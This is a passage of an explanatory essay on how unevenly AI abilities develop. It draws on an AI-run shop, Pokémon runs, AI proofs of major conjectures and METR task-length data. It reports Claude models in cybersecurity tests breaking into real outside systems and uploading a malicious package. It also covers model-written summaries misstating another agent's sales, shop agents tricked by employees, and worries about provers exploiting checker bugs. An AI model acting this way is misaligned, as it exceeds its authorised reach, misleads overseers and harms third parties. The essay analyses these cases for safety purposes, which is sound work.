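A second AI agent acted as chief executive, setting targets and approving financial decisions. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the shop gave away half as many items. But the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic gave them firmer instructions. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. This result suggests that the shopkeeper's main problem was poor judgement, because a supervisor with a narrower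 job should have caught more of its mistakes if the problem had been a lack of memory or attention.

The remaining failures mostly involved people trying to trick or test the agents. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until someone told them about a 1958 American law that bans onion futures. Many human shopkeepers would not have known about the law either. When someone reported a theft, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. In a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted the same way. The shopkeeper believed the claim and eventually announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive.

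The agents running the shop have largely stopped selling at a loss, as they often did early on, but they were still gullible at the end of 2025. Anthropic says they became much better at business with people acting in good faith but still needed a great deal of human support. Employees spent months trying to get free things out of the shop, which is a harsher test than most new shopkeepers face. The Go program KataGo similarly plays ordinary games superbly but loses to opponents who look for its weaknesses.

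### A merchandise contest

AI Digest runs the AI Village, in which models from several companies work toward open-ended goals and talk to one another. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* describes a contest in which each agent had to open an online shop for merchandise such as T-shirts. The agent with the most profit would win. A human organiser helped with steps that required proof of identity.

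Claude Opus 4 won. According to the organiser's final message, which AI Digest published, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made $68 and OpenAI's o3 made $39, each from eight orders, and Gemini made $22 from four. With so few orders, the ranking is weak evidence of which model was better at running a shop, and several more sales could have changed the lower places.

The agents' mistakes about their own results are more informative. OpenAI's o3 believed it had no orders. The organiser thought that Claude Opus 4 had misread the sales page, and that o3 and Gemini had perhaps not looked at it lately. If so, Claude's error was one of perception, while o3 and Gemini failed at steering, because an agent trying to make money has to find out what is selling, and that information was on its own website.

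Accounts written by the models are also unreliable as evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in a summary for AI Digest that technical problems kept Gemini from ever listing a product, but the organiser credited Gemini with four orders. Gemini's own account is titled *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. A reader who saw only the summary would wrongly conclude that Gemini had sold nothing.

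### Claude and Gemini play Pokémon

In Pokémon Red, a video game for children, the player explores towns and caves, trains creatures to fight and solves puzzles. David Hershey of Anthropic began having Claude play it in 2024. At the time, leaving the first house and finding the professor who starts the story counted as notable progress for the model, according to Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*.

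Claude finished the game in May 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished the nearly identical Pokémon Blue a year earlier, but with more help from its software. *Claude Plays Pokémon: Opus 4.5 Follow-Up* argues that Claude's runs are the best test of progress in the models themselves, because other projects help the model more. Gemini has since finished the game with less help, including once in about March 2026 with a set-up comparable to Claude's.

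*A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026) describes how three versions of Claude handled the same obstacles. Claude Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 reasoning steps in an office building, more than it had spent on the whole game up to that point. It needed a key card that was lying on the floor, but it often failed to see objects on the ground and was convinced they were worthless. It then crossed a large maze in only 8,000 steps by searching methodically and keeping good notes. Later, it spent 112,000 steps in a mansion, where it could not work out which switches opened which barriers and kept writing false conclusions in its notes.

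Opus 4.6 reached the final cave, Victory Road, in about 30,000 steps, fewer than its predecessor had spent in either building. The player has to push boulders onto floor switches to get through the cave. Opus 4.6 was stuck there for months, apparently because it couldn't see the switches. Opus 4.7 could see them, solved the puzzles and won.

This looks like strong support for the shared-core view, since better eyesight removed an obstacle that had blocked two models, but a viewer who had followed the runs argued in the comments that Opus 4.6 had failed mostly at reasoning and strategy. It noticed that one tile on the floor looked different, which made that tile the obvious place to put a boulder. It sometimes wrote that the tile might be a switch, but usually dismissed it as decoration. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, then deleted the note while tidying its memory.

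Both accounts may be partly right, but we can't separate them from this record because Opus 4.7 improved in several ways at once. It was quicker than Opus 4.5 to notice that it was stuck and try something else, so the endless loops people associated with earlier versions were less of a problem. Changing approach sometimes hurt it. For example, it left a dark tunnel to fetch a lamp it didn't need, since the software already marked the walkable squares. It also had a switch recorded in its notes and screenshots, but still took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing one boulder to the left.

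The software had also changed. Opus 4.7 could zoom in on the screen, save screenshots and press more buttons in one turn, though it could see the switches without zooming. But the new software lacked some of the earlier hints and an assistant that had criticised the player's moves. Nobody has tested the older models with the new software. Opus 4.7 was also lucky to have thrown away an item that lets the player escape from caves. Earlier versions had used it when stuck, losing their progress each time.

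The models' training data also included Pokémon walkthroughs, and the models often mention details from them, such as the floor on which a key is hidden. They do not seem to have memorised the solutions to individual puzzles, so their performance on those puzzles is better evidence of steering.

In a 2025 Pokémon run, Gemini used an item called Full Heal as if it restored health, though it only cures conditions such as poisoning. Poor vision does not explain this mistake well, and neither does missing knowledge, since the model answered correctly when someone asked it directly what the item does. It did not use what it knew when making the decision. It also spent hours solving Victory Road again after defeats, although it could have flown straight to the final battles.

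*The PokeAgent Challenge* (2025) is closer to a controlled comparison. It provides standard tests of battling and finishing a Pokémon game quickly, and more than 100 teams took part in a competition based on it. The results show considerable gaps between language models, specialist systems trained by reinforcement learning, and the best human players. Such gaps would appear whichever of the three views is true, since specialists have also had far more practice at the game.

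### The proofs of late 2026

Models have done far better in mathematics than in any of these jobs. The first fairly famous open problem settled by a language model was the Erdős unit distance conjecture, in May 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes what followed. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October, it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

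The amount of human guidance varied. Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and chose the direction. The plan was to combine two ideas that had already worked in a much simpler setting, and Alpöge looked for a situation in the real problem that resembled that setting. By Alpöge's account, Claude then outpaced Alpöge and supplied many of the surprising steps. One was to apply a known operation about √*X* times in a row for a sum of length *X*, which is about a thousand times for a sum of a million terms.

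Some results needed less human help. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October, OpenAI released a refutation by its AI, with a machine-checked proof. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) and says an internal Claude model found the central algorithm with no human input.

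OpenAI's agents reached their Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours without human input, but *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) stresses the earlier human research that the solution built on. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof and later announced a stronger result.

The Riemann proof came from Claude, a general-purpose family of models that also writes software and runs shops, rather than from a system built only to prove theorems. Outsiders do not know how much additional mathematical training the companies gave their internal models, so "general-purpose" is a better description of what the models can be used for than of how they learned to prove things.

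### What the proof checkers did

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct a day later. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the argument. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

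People could check the proof long before they could understand it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker verified the whole proof in under half an hour. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. It relies on thirteen intermediate claims that it does not prove outright.

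Checkers also help while a proof is being written, because they reject a faulty step at once. Rubinstein's independent check covered 1,484,729 definitions and theorems, some of them from Mathlib. If each had a one in 100,000 chance of containing an error and nothing caught the errors, the proof would contain about 15 on average, and the chance of it containing none would be less than one in a million. With a checker, a model can make many mistakes and still finish, as long as it can repair each one.

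This helped Claude with another very long task. In September 2026, it translated the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with limited human guidance (Udinmwen, 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*). The shopkeeper model had no such help, because nothing rejected a bad price when it quoted one, and the loss appeared only later, combined with the effects of everything else that had happened in the shop.

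Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people began to worry that AI agents would exploit bugs in proof checkers instead of writing the proofs they had been asked for. AI had become very good at finding bugs, and a number of bugs turned up in Lean and other checkers in 2026. Breitner, who wrote one of the two formally verified checkers, has not yet seen an agent try to exploit such a bug without being told to.

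### The positions of 2021 against the record

In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky about general steering skill, Ngo suggested that an AI trained to prove theorems could become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals about the world. Such an AI would understand mathematics more deeply than people do, but perhaps only mathematics, or mathematics and some other sciences. He also thought that mathematics depends much more on recognising patterns than running a company does. A chief executive needs long-term memory, motivation and coherence over long periods.

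Yudkowsky thought this underestimated how much proving theorems has in common with other reasoning. Human mathematicians pursue goals too, such as proving one result on the way to another. But he did not rule out a shallow prover, which might memorise a huge number of simple patterns by practising on its own, and rely on wide memory and deep search instead of abstract understanding. He thought such a system might be able to prove the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory, though he was not sure.

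The provers of 2026 differ from the systems in that debate. Ngo's claim was about an AI trained on theorems, whereas Claude has also learned from a vast amount of text about people and has practised acting in the world. Its proofs show that a model can be superb at mathematics, but they don't show that a model trained only on mathematics would stay harmless or narrow. Breitner's observation is only weak evidence for Ngo's picture of a prover that sticks to its task, because an agent that can write the proof has little reason to cheat.

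Ngo's comparison with a chief executive has proved more accurate. Models reached the top level of mathematics while their business judgement still looked poor. But the failures and successes mostly come from different generations of models, which weakens the contrast. The shopkeeper that ignored the Irn-Bru offer was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is more than a year and a half older than the Riemann proof, and the second phase of the shop ended almost a year before the proof. A fairer comparison comes from May 2026, when an OpenAI model settled the Erdős problem and Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of a day on one boulder. Those models came from different companies, but their results suggest that abilities were uneven within a single generation.

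The reason Ngo gave has held up less well. Models managed an 11-day translation project and an 88-hour search, both of which require coherence over long periods, so length alone cannot explain their failures in shops. A likelier explanation is that mathematics gives quick and reliable feedback, while customers give slow feedback and sometimes lie.

It is still unclear whether the Riemann proof shows deep reasoning or the combination of wide memory and deep search that Yudkowsky describes. Alpöge's account suggests real abstraction, since in it Claude carried an idea from a toy problem into a much harder setting. The original proof's enormous length might suggest brute force, but most of that length was unnecessary, since a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter, appeared on 25 November. If mathematicians eventually find a few central ideas in the argument, that will be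 evidence against the memory-and-search explanation. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough to tell whether it contains the new mathematics people had hoped for.

Either answer would leave open whether the skill extends beyond mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reaction that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. This is a claim about training methods, which can be general even when each trained network is not, as with AlphaGo, so it could be true even on the separate-skills view. If developers can train a model to excel at any testable task, and AI research is testable enough, then success in mathematics could be an alarming sign even if no skill at proving theorems carries over to anything else. Williams raises the possibility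 that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim, because nobody can quickly test a wedding plan.

The record therefore supports Ngo's view of how far skill at mathematics could exceed practical judgement. It does not show whether the two depend on the same reasoning, which was the main point on which Yudkowsky disagreed with him here.

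Selection bias is a smaller problem for the Riemann hypothesis than for most AI successes. A company can try its model on many open problems and announce only those it solves. OpenAI's 706 results would be a success rate of 71% if it had tried 1,000 problems and 7% if it had tried 10,000. But as Yudkowsky pointed out, people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for decades, so it didn't become famous only because it happened to be easy for AI. Few experts expected it to be solved so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

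### Security tests that reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

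In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The false instructions were part of the cause, since people told they are in a drill may also explain away signs of a real emergency. Calculating a rate from these four incidents would require knowing how many tests ran normally.

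The models were good at steering but bad at prediction. They could find a way into a protected system, but they failed to conclude from the evidence that it belonged to somebody. The shopkeeper made a similar mistake when it believed whatever its customers told it. That misplaced trust lost it money, which made it worse at its task, whereas the mistake in the security tests didn't stop the models from breaking in and led them to break into real systems.

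This is a problem for the suggestion by Morris and colleagues that a jagged system may be easier to control because it needs people to make up for the abilities it lacks. The suggestion holds when the model needs the missing ability to succeed. Here the missing ability was recognising when to stop, and the models could carry on without it.

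## Trends across model generations and forecasts of whether unevenness will shrink

Any safety that comes from a model's weaknesses lasts only as long as the weaknesses do, so it matters whether the abilities of newer models are becoming more even. The trend is also weak evidence on whether skill at steering outcomes is general.

### Two generations of Gemini

Morris and colleagues calculated their jaggedness index, the spread of a model's scores relative to people's, for two successive Google models. On the same two tests it fell from 1.50 to 0.91:

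| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics, out of 15 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Standardised score | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual puzzles | 41% | 75% |
| Standardised score | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

The newer model improved on both tests, but its score rose about five times as much on the visual puzzles, from well below the average person's to somewhat above it.

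Part of the fall may come from the mathematics test, which has only 15 questions. Full marks would give a standardised score of 2.50, so Gemini 3 Pro had almost no room to score higher. A model with full marks on both tests would score 2.50 and 1.57, which gives an index of 0.47. Models that keep improving on these two tests will therefore end up looking fairly even, however uneven their real abilities are.

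Clipping can also make the index fall, although it played no part in the fall above, because none of the four scores reached the limit of 3. Suppose an older model's true scores are 1 and 6, and its successor's are 3.5 and 10. After clipping, the older model's scores are 1 and 3, which gives an index of 1, and the successor's are both 3, which gives an index of 0. The index falls to 0 even though the true gap grew from 5 standard deviations to 6.5. This is harmless for someone who only wants to know whether a model is still worse than people at anything, but misleading for someone who wants to know whether its abilities are converging.

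### Task length in different domains

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with no maximum score. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 50% of the time. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. It assumed that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time task length doubles. On METR's software tasks, that factor is about 1.8, so a model with a horizon of 100 minutes completes about 65% of 50-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks.

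These were the results for models up to early 2025:

| Domain | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and software | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not applicable |

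A time horizon isn't meaningful for video, because a video's length barely affects how hard the questions about it are. Driving was falling further behind. In two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows about 2.3-fold.

Whether the gap between software and computer use is shrinking depends on the scale. Suppose that software has a horizon of 100 minutes and computer use one of 2 minutes, and that both double every four months:

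| | Software horizon | Computer-use horizon | One-hour software tasks completed | One-hour computer-use tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 minutes | 2 minutes | 61% | 5% |
| After two years | 107 hours | 2.1 hours | 98% | 66% |
| After four years | 6,800 hours | 137 hours | Over 99% | 99% |

Computer use stays behind by a factor of 50 throughout, a lag of just under two years. The gap in hours grows enormously, but on a test of one-hour tasks, the gap in scores shrinks from 56 percentage points to almost nothing. People who disagree about whether unevenness is shrinking may be describing the same trend on different scales.

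The growth rates are also uncertain. METR had very little data on domains with short horizons, so it could not tell whether weak domains tend to catch up or stagnate. It suspects that benchmarks over-represent domains where progress is fast.

Equal doubling times may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's software data and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AIs than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of computer use, the weaker domain may have kept pace only because its time horizon was still in the range where gains are easier.

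Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain the large gap in computer use. On OSWorld, one of the benchmarks, they accounted for 75% of the failures its creators examined. If a model completes 20% of tasks and clicks cause three-quarters of its failures, perfect clicking could raise its score to as much as 80%. That gain would come from fixing a supporting ability, which would fit the shared-core view. But METR points out that models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read the structure of a page as text, so clicks may not explain the whole gap.

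Abilities are also uneven within a single domain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for a GPT-5 agent. This figure is an average over tasks that may have little in common except their length. On software tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

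### The 2026 measurements

By 2026, METR was running out of long tasks and considered horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable. A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon of GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

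Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result is hard to interpret without knowing how many human designs the researchers would have found useful, but the second suggests a real gap.

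A similar gap between benchmarks and everyday work appears at AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that these agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running trained models). All of these tasks are part of AI research, so the agents' abilities vary widely even within a fairly narrow occupation.

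*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal figures with estimates based on benchmarks. At a success rate of 80%, the estimated task length is 33 times what OpenAI measured internally and 41 times what Google did. Part of this difference may arise because METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and a job that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours could take a newcomer much longer. This is unlikely to explain a factor of 33, though, and METR has itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

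### Mollick's successive accounts

Ethan Mollick has been describing this uneven frontier of model abilities since 2023, and the weak spots have moved each time. The models of 2023 could not do very hard mathematics. In late 2025, Mollick wrote in the newsletter One Useful Thing that models had become good at it but still struggled with simple visual puzzles, running a vending machine and retaining what they learned.

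The 2025 post also explains why some gaps close suddenly. The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole technical system. For slide presentations, that problem was image generation. Models could already decide what should go on a slide, but they had to draw it by writing code. Once Google had an image model that produced clear text and detailed pictures, its software could create each slide as an image. This fits the shared-core view, since the model's planning did not have to improve.

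A very small gap in a model's abilities can also keep it from finishing a large job. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to redo 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies, in two days. Traditional methods would have taken about 12 years of work. But the model could not open supplementary files or email the original researchers for unpublished data, so a person had to handle those cases.

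In November 2026, Mollick gave Claude Fable 5.2 a wider range of work. It turned a small USB keyboard into a games console on its first attempt, apparently without any public instructions to follow. It also wrote a business plan that would have impressed Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, if a team of MBA students had written it. Mollick stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business.

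The remaining gaps were in taste and judgement. Mollick asked for a fun website based on a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable's first version was accurate but joyless, with 15 weeks of lessons and tests. When he asked for something beautiful, Fable made a children's game with bells to ring. It also explained the effects of a poem's rhythm without taking into account what Auden had written about it. Fable did not identify any of these problems itself, though each took only minutes to fix.

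Mollick wonders whether this was a difference in taste, a badly specified request or a weakness in the model. Some of it looks like a weakness in steering, which includes noticing when a result falls short of the goal. The original request was for something that would teach people about poetry rather than punish them, and the first version missed that goal.

The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) recounts another of Mollick's tests, in which Fable led a team of agents that built 328 virtual worlds in two days. When Mollick told it to stop adding worlds and polish the existing ones, the agents created a bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules. Fable could keep a very complicated project moving but failed to stop at a sensible point.

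These accounts come from one user who chose different tasks each time, so they don't measure a trend. Developers can also train away a weakness once people can measure it, so the weaknesses that remain will tend to be hard to measure, notably those in taste and judgement. Mollick calls the present stage "Jagged AGI" and wonders, a bit anxiously, how long it will last.

### Reasons to expect lasting unevenness

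In an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University gave reasons why unevenness may last. Toner points out that reinforcement learning works best where a program can tell good results from bad ones. It may take years to learn whether a business strategy worked. Arranging summer camps for several children isn't intellectually demanding, but it is hard to write a program that scores the result. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites AI researcher Jason Wei's "verifier's rule", which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily the result can be checked.

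Developers can partly get around this by having people or other models grade the work. These graders are less reliable than a proof checker, and a model may learn to get high grades without doing the job well. But training with an unreliable grader can still improve a model, so this is a better reason to expect slower progress in such domains than a permanent gap.

Another of Toner's reasons is that some work depends on context that is hard to give a model. A program's code is already text that a model can read, but a colleague of Toner's who manages research grants has to know several awkward computer systems, which guidance is out of date, and whom to ask for an exception. A model that could handle all this at Georgetown might have to start again at another university. However, new employees also start without this knowledge and acquire it by asking around, so the gap would probably shrink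 a great deal if models could permanently retain what they learned on the job.

Some work also involves adversaries. An army's enemies will try to trick its AI, while a scientist using AI for research has no reason to. Developers can train models against attacks, but attackers adapt. After KataGo's developers trained it on the positions that had defeated it, researchers found new ways to win. Models could remain weaker at adversarial work than at other work even if they steadily improve, because the task gets harder as the opponents learn.

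Toner's remaining reason is that much work is physical, including some that looks purely intellectual. An event planner can do a lot online but benefits from walking round the venue. A senior scientist at a chemistry laboratory where Toner's husband once worked could in theory have given advice by video, but that advice would have drawn on decades of handling equipment. Robots can already run some experiments, such as mixing compounds and measuring their properties, but they are much less suited to research that involves building a part, finding that it doesn't quite work and building another.

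Models could lack context and the means to act physically for decades even if one steering skill serves every domain, because these are gaps in supporting abilities. Resisting adversaries is partly a steering skill, since it requires anticipating what other people are trying to do. Whether results can be checked bears most directly on whether steering skill is general, because it determines where models get to practise steering. If models stay bad at tasks whose results nobody can check, despite having enough knowledge and access, then practice elsewhere has not given them a general skill.

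Andrej Karpathy explains jaggedness by arguing that models become strong where developers can reward them, so their strengths also depend partly on what developers choose to train. Laboratories work on coding partly because it sells and speeds up their own research, and few have as strong a reason to work on summer camps. Those priorities can change, and Mollick observes that mathematics improved rapidly once it had become an obvious barrier. If models' abilities reflect what laboratories choose to train, they may stay uneven overall while the specific weaknesses change.

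### Two formal models

Two mathematical models from 2026 give conditions under which scaling leaves unevenness in place. In Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, tasks are points on a line. The AI knows the right answer at randomly scattered points and estimates the answers in between. Correct answers vary like a random walk, so for a task at distance *a* from the nearest known point on one side and *b* from the nearest on the other, the expected squared error is

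*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

With *λ* known points per unit of length, the average error over all tasks is 1/(3*λ*). Doubling the number of points halves the average error, but the gaps between points remain just as irregular relative to their average length.

Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the distance, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. The formula gives errors of 0.5 and 2 in the middle of the two spans. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and reduces the errors to 0.25 and 1. The larger error is still four times the smaller, but both are now acceptable to a user who can tolerate an error of 1.

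The result depends on scattering the new points at random. If an engineer instead puts one pylon in the middle of each 8-metre span, the longest span is again 4 metres, with half as many new pylons, and the worst error is only twice the smallest. Developers who look for weaknesses and train on them do something similar. Gans treats more regular coverage as a separate way to improve a model. The scaling result is therefore a reason to expect lasting unevenness only to the extent that developers don't know where the gaps are.

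In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) model different abilities as sharing a limited training budget and measure unevenness by the variance of the gains. In a simple version, a developer spends nine units of training on mathematics and one on planning, and each unit yields one point of ability. The gains are 9 and 1, with a variance of 16. Doubling the budget with the same split raises the gains to 18 and 2 and the variance to 64. Splitting the budget equally would make the gains equal.

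The result changes if training one ability also improves the other, which Shu and Wei call positive coupling. If each unit spent on either ability adds half a point to the other, the original budget produces gains of 9.5 and 5.5, and the variance drops to 4. If it adds a full point, both gains are 10 and the variance is 0. The shared-core and separate-skills views differ on how strong this coupling is between distant domains. The model takes that strength as an input, so it can't show which view is right.

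Their main theorem, that uneven training leads to uneven gains, also needs a stronger assumption than they make. Suppose one unit of training goes to mathematics when each unit yields two points, and two units go to planning later, when each yields only one. Both abilities gain two points even though the training is uneven. The theorem would hold if a unit of training were equally effective throughout.

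Neither model includes human performance, so a system could be uneven in Gans's sense, or in Shu and Wei's, and still be better than people at every task.

### Reasons to expect the gaps to close

Models may become more even simply because developers can train them on more domains. In Shu and Wei's model, adding a training objective for a neglected ability raises its share of the budget. But filling gaps one at a time would also produce a more even profile if the skills were separate. Recording how much practice each new domain takes would be more informative. If the fiftieth domain needed only a small fraction of the practice that similar early ones did, the model would be accumulating something general.

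Transfer could also close gaps that nobody trains for. In the experiments on small models, transfer was strong between neighbouring domains but weak between distant ones, so this argument depends on larger models or broader training producing much stronger transfer.

Toner describes the argument that once AI can do AI research, it can fix whatever it is still bad at, though she doubts people should skip straight to that endpoint. Morris and colleagues expect unevenness to last but allow that a sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning and remove its relative weaknesses. OpenAI states in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

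At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and METR's tests suggest that models remain weak at this kind of judgement. Automated research also requires a way to tell whether a change has helped. Faster researchers can build more simulated shops, but they can't make a five-year business strategy produce results sooner. Automated research is therefore likely to close gaps fastest where people can already measure success, and might widen other gaps for a while.

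Another argument is that learning to do long software projects could make models better at less checkable work too. A program can check a small function in seconds, but it is much harder to check whether a month of work has produced software that is useful, easy to maintain and free of subtle faults. If models learn to do such projects well, they must be learning to judge their progress without quick feedback, and the same skill should help with business strategy. On this argument, domains differ less in how easily work can be checked than they seem to, because work in every domain becomes hard to check when the tasks are long enough.

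METR's software tasks don't yet show this, because programs can score even the long ones. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of only running tests. The argument is still a good guide to what would count as evidence. Success on long software projects, as judged by the people who have to use and maintain the code, would be better evidence of skill at business strategy than passing tests on long projects.

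In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) doubts that human judgement is especially hard for AI to match. AI has already matched or surpassed people at several abilities that evolution rewarded, including recognising faces and producing language, so an ability's evolutionary history doesn't guarantee that people will stay ahead. AI may come to match people at scientific taste too. Coey adds that science might not even be the last area in which AI overtakes people. An AI might repeat Einstein's discoveries of 1905 from what people knew in 1904, but still be worse than the best human at selling business software.

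### Three possible outcomes

"Unevenness will shrink" can mean several things. The following table uses made-up scores in standard deviations above the human average, and compares the jaggedness index with and without clipping at 3:

| | Mathematics | Running a shop | Clipped index | Unclipped index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | −1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both pass human level, but a gap remains | 10 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.25 |
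| The gap closes | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The shop stays below human level | 10 | −1 | 2.00 | 5.50 |

The clipped index is the same for the second and third rows, and it shows no change in the last row even though the gap has nearly tripled.

Mollick's 2025 post discusses a drawing by the writer Tomas Pueyo in which the whole frontier of AI ability passes human level while remaining jagged. A model might be worse at running a vending machine than at other tasks, but better at it than any person. Coey thinks people who judge AI by its worst performance will be badly surprised, because by the time its weakest ability matches people's, its other abilities will be far beyond theirs. This outcome would be weak evidence for or against a shared core, since either view can account for any set of scores.

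If the gaps close, how they close matters more than the final profile of abilities. Better vision and lasting memory might make a model good, within one generation, at dozens of jobs it was never trained to do, which would be strong evidence for a shared core. If each gap instead closed only after its own large training effort, the same final profile would fit separate skills about as well as a shared core.

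Mollick thinks some abilities may stay below human level while others become superhuman. He gives permanent memory as an example of a problem that may be harder to solve than researchers expect. A lasting gap in memory would be compatible with a shared core of skill at steering outcomes, but if models kept failing at jobs for which they had all the supporting abilities, that would be strong evidence against it.

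### Weak spots and confinement

Relying on a system's weaknesses to keep it in one domain is risky if those weaknesses are accidental. An AI that designs molecules but cannot run a company or persuade anyone seems fairly safe to use for chemistry, but if nobody has shown why it lacks those other abilities or what would produce them, the developer's next model may well have them. Often the developer is trying to remove the weaknesses, because they also make the product less useful. Mollick expects such bottlenecks to disappear with little warning.

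People may work around a model's weak spot before the next model is released. Coey describes work in which every step has to succeed. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and a model succeeds 95% of the time at nine of them but only 10% of the time at the last. It completes the plan about 6% of the time. If a person, another model or a better tool can do the weak step with 95% reliability, the success rate rises to about 60%, without any change to the original model. Coey expects people to reorganise work in this way because it is worthwhile, and someone with harmful aims could do the same.

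A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model will stay limited until testers have looked for an easy way to raise the score, such as the software that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in unfamiliar games. To test whether a weakness would keep a model out of a forbidden domain, testers would have to give it good notes, suitable tools and capable helpers, and then try training it further in that domain. If a little of this help or training removes the weakness, developers have to limit the system through restricted access, close monitoring or its goals.

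Morris and colleagues suggest tracking a model's weakest abilities as well as its strongest. They think new dangerous strengths become more likely as the weakest abilities improve, because complex harmful plans usually combine several abilities. Tracking the weakest abilities would give some warning, but less when a single fix improves several of them at once.

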